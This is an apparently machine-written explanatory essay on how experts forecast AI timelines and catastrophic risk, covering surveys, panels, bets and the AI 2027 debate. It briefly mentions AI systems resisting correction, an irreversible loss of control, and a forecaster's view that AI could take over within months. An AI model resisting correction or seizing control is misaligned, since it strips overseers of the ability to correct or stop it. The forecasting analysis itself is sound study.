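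*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that different people answered the two questions, so the gap does not mean that any respondent contradicted themselves. But both groups came from the same population, and their answers were more than half a century apart in every round, so the researchers as a group do not have one coherent forecast for a survey to measure. Portfolio reports that the survey does not clearly explain the size of the gap, although differences in definition and wording may contribute. Thinking about occupations may bring to mind particular jobs that seem hard to automate, much as adding branches to an outcome tree changes people's answers. The gap does not show which wording produces the better forecast.

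AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to the two question wordings and showing the range that covers the middle half of respondents. The range is useful because researchers disagree widely. Combining the answers is reasonable if there is no reason to prefer either wording, but the resulting date is a compromise between two inconsistent forecasts.

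Respondents to the same survey also estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. The mean suggests a smaller change of opinion than the median does. People tend to give round numbers, so the median can double when a modest share of respondents move from 5% to 10%.

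The 1,580 researchers in the 2024 results were not a representative sample of the AI industry. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because they now publish less in the journals and conferences AI Impacts drew its list from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when the results appeared.

These researchers disagreed about what to do even when they gave similar probabilities. Just over half gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance, but 34% wanted AI to develop faster, 34% wanted it to develop more slowly, and 29% preferred the pace at the time.

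### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public every month for three years. Because the same panel answers each time, FRI can see who changes their mind and score forecasts as questions resolve. FRI found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

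Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists. FRI's definition requires AI to outperform a top-tenth professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. If AGI does arrive before 2100, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. That condition is easy to overlook. Taken together, the experts' two medians imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050:

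0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

The AI Impacts respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task, including physical ones, by 2042. LEAP's experts gave lower odds to what sounds like an easier achievement by 2050. The surveys differ in their wording as well as their respondents. LEAP's definition refers to occupations, and asking about occupations also produces later dates in the AI Impacts surveys.

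LEAP's experts may also be underestimating the pace of AI progress. FRI says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is doing so substantially, as experts and superforecasters both did in the 2022 tournament. But benchmark results are weaker evidence about when AI will outperform professionals at their jobs, which is the subject of the AGI question.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from the ninth wave of the LEAP survey, from May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's answers.

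| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures cover two branches of an outcome tree but do not include the probability of each branch. An earlier LEAP question asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best description of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) at first mistakenly presented the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. It corrected both its post, *Introducing LEAP*, and the report after criticism in the post's comments and from a blogger called titotal.

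The distinction affects how forecasts can be used. Suppose one forecaster is sure that the evidence in 2030 will be ambiguous and that 30% of the panel will call progress rapid. She answers 30%, although she sees no chance that most panellists will choose that scenario. Another forecaster gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects every panellist to choose it if it happens and none to choose it otherwise. The average share he expects is also 30%, but the most likely share is zero. An analyst can't safely use either forecaster's answer as a branch weight without knowing how that forecaster read the question.

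For a forecaster who held the conditional forecasts in the table, the pace of progress to 2030 would be a strong crux. If she gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance and the slow one 80%, her overall risk estimate by 2100 would be 3.6%. Learning which scenario occurred would be worth about 7% as much as perfect knowledge on FRI's scale, compared with about 5% for a typical best crux among the worried participants in the 2023 project. This is consistent with that project's finding that timelines explained almost none of the gap between its two groups, because both gave powerful AI similar odds of arriving this century.

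Some of the panel's disagreement was about how to classify events. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Those who gave AI a higher share argued that it is becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others treated pandemics or wars as separate dangers. Two panelists could therefore expect the same events and still attribute different shares of the risk to AI.

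Survey estimates may also depend on how researchers divide up the risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, the panel judged 18 of 24 separate risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophe were over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% or more.

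LEAP's experts gave much lower odds to an event that requires far fewer deaths. Their median was 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. They gave such an event, if it happened at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which implies a probability of about 16% by then. The 24 risks overlap, so the Delphi panel's overall estimate could have been much lower than 85%, but nobody can calculate it from the list. Long lists also tend to raise people's estimates.

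### What public arguments are about

Most people who argue about AI in public never give the numbers that surveys collect. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025; revised September 2026) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The models divided each opinion into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones, and classed each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgment.

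For existential risk, Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. In about 82% of these 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other. The researchers then used the models to look for each pair's root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were settled.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
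|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts make up about two-thirds of the root disagreements but less than two-fifths of the premises. The disagreement between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superhuman AI cannot be controlled, is typical. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world with many well-behaved AI systems could recover from the failure of a bad one.

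The mix of disagreements depends on the subject. In arguments about jobs, forecasts made up nearly half of the root disagreements. In arguments about AI companions, value judgments made up about a third of all disagreements, because people differed over whether a relationship with a machine could count as real connection. That sample was too small to show that values were more divisive than expected from their share of the premises.

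Koçak and colleagues point out that FRI's 2023 project also traced most of the dispute over extinction to causal beliefs and forecasts. They argue that their method shows observers much of the same structure of disagreement without months of meetings. It cannot fully replace the meetings, because it lacks the probabilities needed to calculate how much answering a question would change anyone's view, and speakers who never met could not clear up misunderstandings. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but classifying a disagreement as causal or moral is harder, and the results rely on the models for that.

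The study also provides evidence on whether people worried about AI rely on unusually long arguments. Across all AI topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. The difference is statistically reliable but too small to suggest two different styles of reasoning, at least among podcast guests.

According to the paper, research and critical tests should narrow causal disagreements. This is only partly true for existential risk. Researchers can test whether today's models resist correction, but nobody can safely test whether the world would recover after losing control of a much more capable system.

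### Whose estimates a public event moves

Public argument changes some people's estimates. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard on his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected beforehand. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. The main question was how likely extinction or similarly severe disempowerment would be if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

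| How much they already knew about the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so their high initial answers are weak evidence of public opinion.

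The pattern across experience levels fits the theory that people learn most from an exchange when the other person knows something they don't. Newcomers heard arguments for the first time, while most of those who already knew the arguments kept their answers. The pattern also fits the result of FRI's 2023 project, in which eight weeks of discussion hardly changed the views of well-informed participants. But only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so there is no good evidence that such events make experts less worried.

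The newcomers changed their minds, but their new views were not necessarily more accurate. The event had one invited speaker, who was also an author of the study, and no comparison group heard a sceptic instead. A persuasive sceptic might have moved the newcomers just as far in the other direction. Their confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret this as greater clarity, but an hour of skilful argument for a false conclusion could have the same effect.

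The event created a disagreement between newcomers to the subject and better-informed attendees. The two groups had started with similar estimates, but afterwards the newcomers tended to give higher ones.

### Bets and dialogues

Forecasters who disagree about the distant future sometimes look for a nearer event to bet on. In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, tried to find one. Christiano expected AI progress to be fast but fairly continuous, while Yudkowsky thought a sudden jump more likely. They struggled to find events on which their odds clearly differed. Their best candidate was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%.

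AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by at least 2 to 1. A single flip landing heads gives 2 to 1 evidence that a coin has two heads rather than being fair. If no AI had succeeded, the result would have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to 1, because both men had thought success unlikely. Like the questions in FRI's tournament, this one tested views on the speed of AI progress, not on its dangers.

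Christiano has since become much more worried about the near future. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause. He may have moved closer to Yudkowsky's level of alarm without accepting Yudkowsky's explanation, since continuous progress can also be very fast. The change came nearly five years after their exchange, and a great deal of new evidence had appeared in that time.

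A 2023 dialogue between three AI timelines researchers shows how long such disputes can take to settle. They discussed when AI would be able to do more than 99% of the jobs that people could do entirely remotely in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Ajeya Cotra's was 13 and Ege Erdil's was 40. The arrival of such AI in 2027 would be strong evidence in Kokotajlo's favour, but its absence would be only modest evidence against him. This is because a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance by then would lose by a likelihood ratio of only two, even to one who considered it impossible.

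### The search for disagreements before 2029

The best-known recent exchange concerns two publications from April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far surpass people. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and predicts that it will change society over decades.

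In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk that November, lists views shared by its writers, who came from both sides. They agreed that AI might match the best humans on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. They thought that strong AGI, meaning human-level AI in the fullest sense, would probably not arrive before 2029. They also thought that until strong AGI arrived, automating parts of AI research would speed up progress, but not dramatically.

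The essay's wording may hide some disagreement, because it describes several outcomes as "possible", or says that none of the authors would be very surprised by them, without giving probabilities. An author who gives an event a 10% chance and another who gives it 70% could both call it possible, although that difference could make the event a useful crux.

The two sides disagree on at least one question that researchers can test fairly soon. In a guide to their position, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events. Scott Alexander, another contributor to *AI 2027*, sees no reason to think human forecasters are already close to the limit of forecasting accuracy.

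Evidence so far supports the shared prediction about benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that the essay mentions, the best model scored under 1% in March 2026. In September, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard setup and 99.9% with one that included context-management features designed by OpenAI. The shared prediction about flight booking cannot be judged before the end of 2029.

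The prediction about research speed is harder to defend. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Whether a doubling counts as dramatic is debatable, which is another problem with the essay's lack of numbers.

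The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed direction since its publication. The table draws on the essay, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and the November 2026 update. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that the company would keep over its entire research staff, even if that staff were made up of the world's best researchers.

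| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2028 (Kokotajlo), 2031 (Lifland) and 2031 (Larsen) |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | 3 to 5 years later than in their previous model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
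| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors of the update think it likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown |

Their stated reasons are mostly new measurements and changes to their own models. Mowshowitz thinks the latest update goes slightly too far and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He also complains that people should have made many of these changes months earlier, on evidence that was already public. If he is right, their earlier forecasts were poorly calibrated to the available evidence, but one late revision is not enough to show it.

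### What agreement until 2029 means for the two methods

Agreement about the near future limits what an adversarial collaboration can achieve. If both sides give the same probability to every event before 2029, they have no convergent crux in that period and will get the same score whatever happens. FRI's tournament had a similar problem with many of its short-run questions.

An outcome tree could show where the two sides disagree. They would give similar probabilities to the branches up to 2029, but very different ones to what follows the automation of AI research. *AI 2027* predicts rapid gains in capability. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles lie outside the AI systems, in the need for real-world data and the slow pace at which institutions adapt, so better technical design would not remove them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes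 that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years and that preliminary evidence makes an intelligence explosion plausible, but it stresses how uncertain the consequences are.

Combining the two trees would be difficult. AI as Normal Technology warns that mixing parts of the two worldviews can produce an inconsistent position, and that if its authors are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong about everything than slightly wrong. This implies that errors on different branches have a common cause, so averaging the two sides' probabilities branch by branch could produce a forecast that neither side finds credible.

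The two sides also prefer different evidence. *Common Ground* said its authors were developing metrics to show in advance which future was approaching. Separately, the *AI 2027* group favours measures of how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies (Lifland et al., *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Narayanan and Kapoor planned to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into a warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields. A high reading would not refute their view, because they consider such capabilities necessary but not always sufficient for real-world effects.

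A forecaster who predicts AI capabilities well may not predict their social effects well. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about 2026, but say its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo has conceded this. If a forecaster is right about capabilities until 2029, that would therefore be limited evidence that they are right about what those capabilities will do to society.

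The November 2026 update may have created the near-term disagreement that workshop participants could not find. Suppose one of its authors gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a 60% chance and an opponent gives it 5%. If one arrived that year, the evidence would favour the author by 12 to 1, and if none did, it would favour the opponent by about 2.4 to 1. Either result would be more informative than the Olympiad bet. But a deliberate slowdown would void the test, and outsiders might find it hard to tell whether a company could do without its researchers.

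Narayanan and Kapoor do not regard self-improving AI as a crux, but they accept that achieving it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong, though they have not said by how much. For the test to be useful, both sides would have to state before the end of 2027 how likely they think the milestone is, who will judge whether a company has reached it, and what they would then believe about the following decade.
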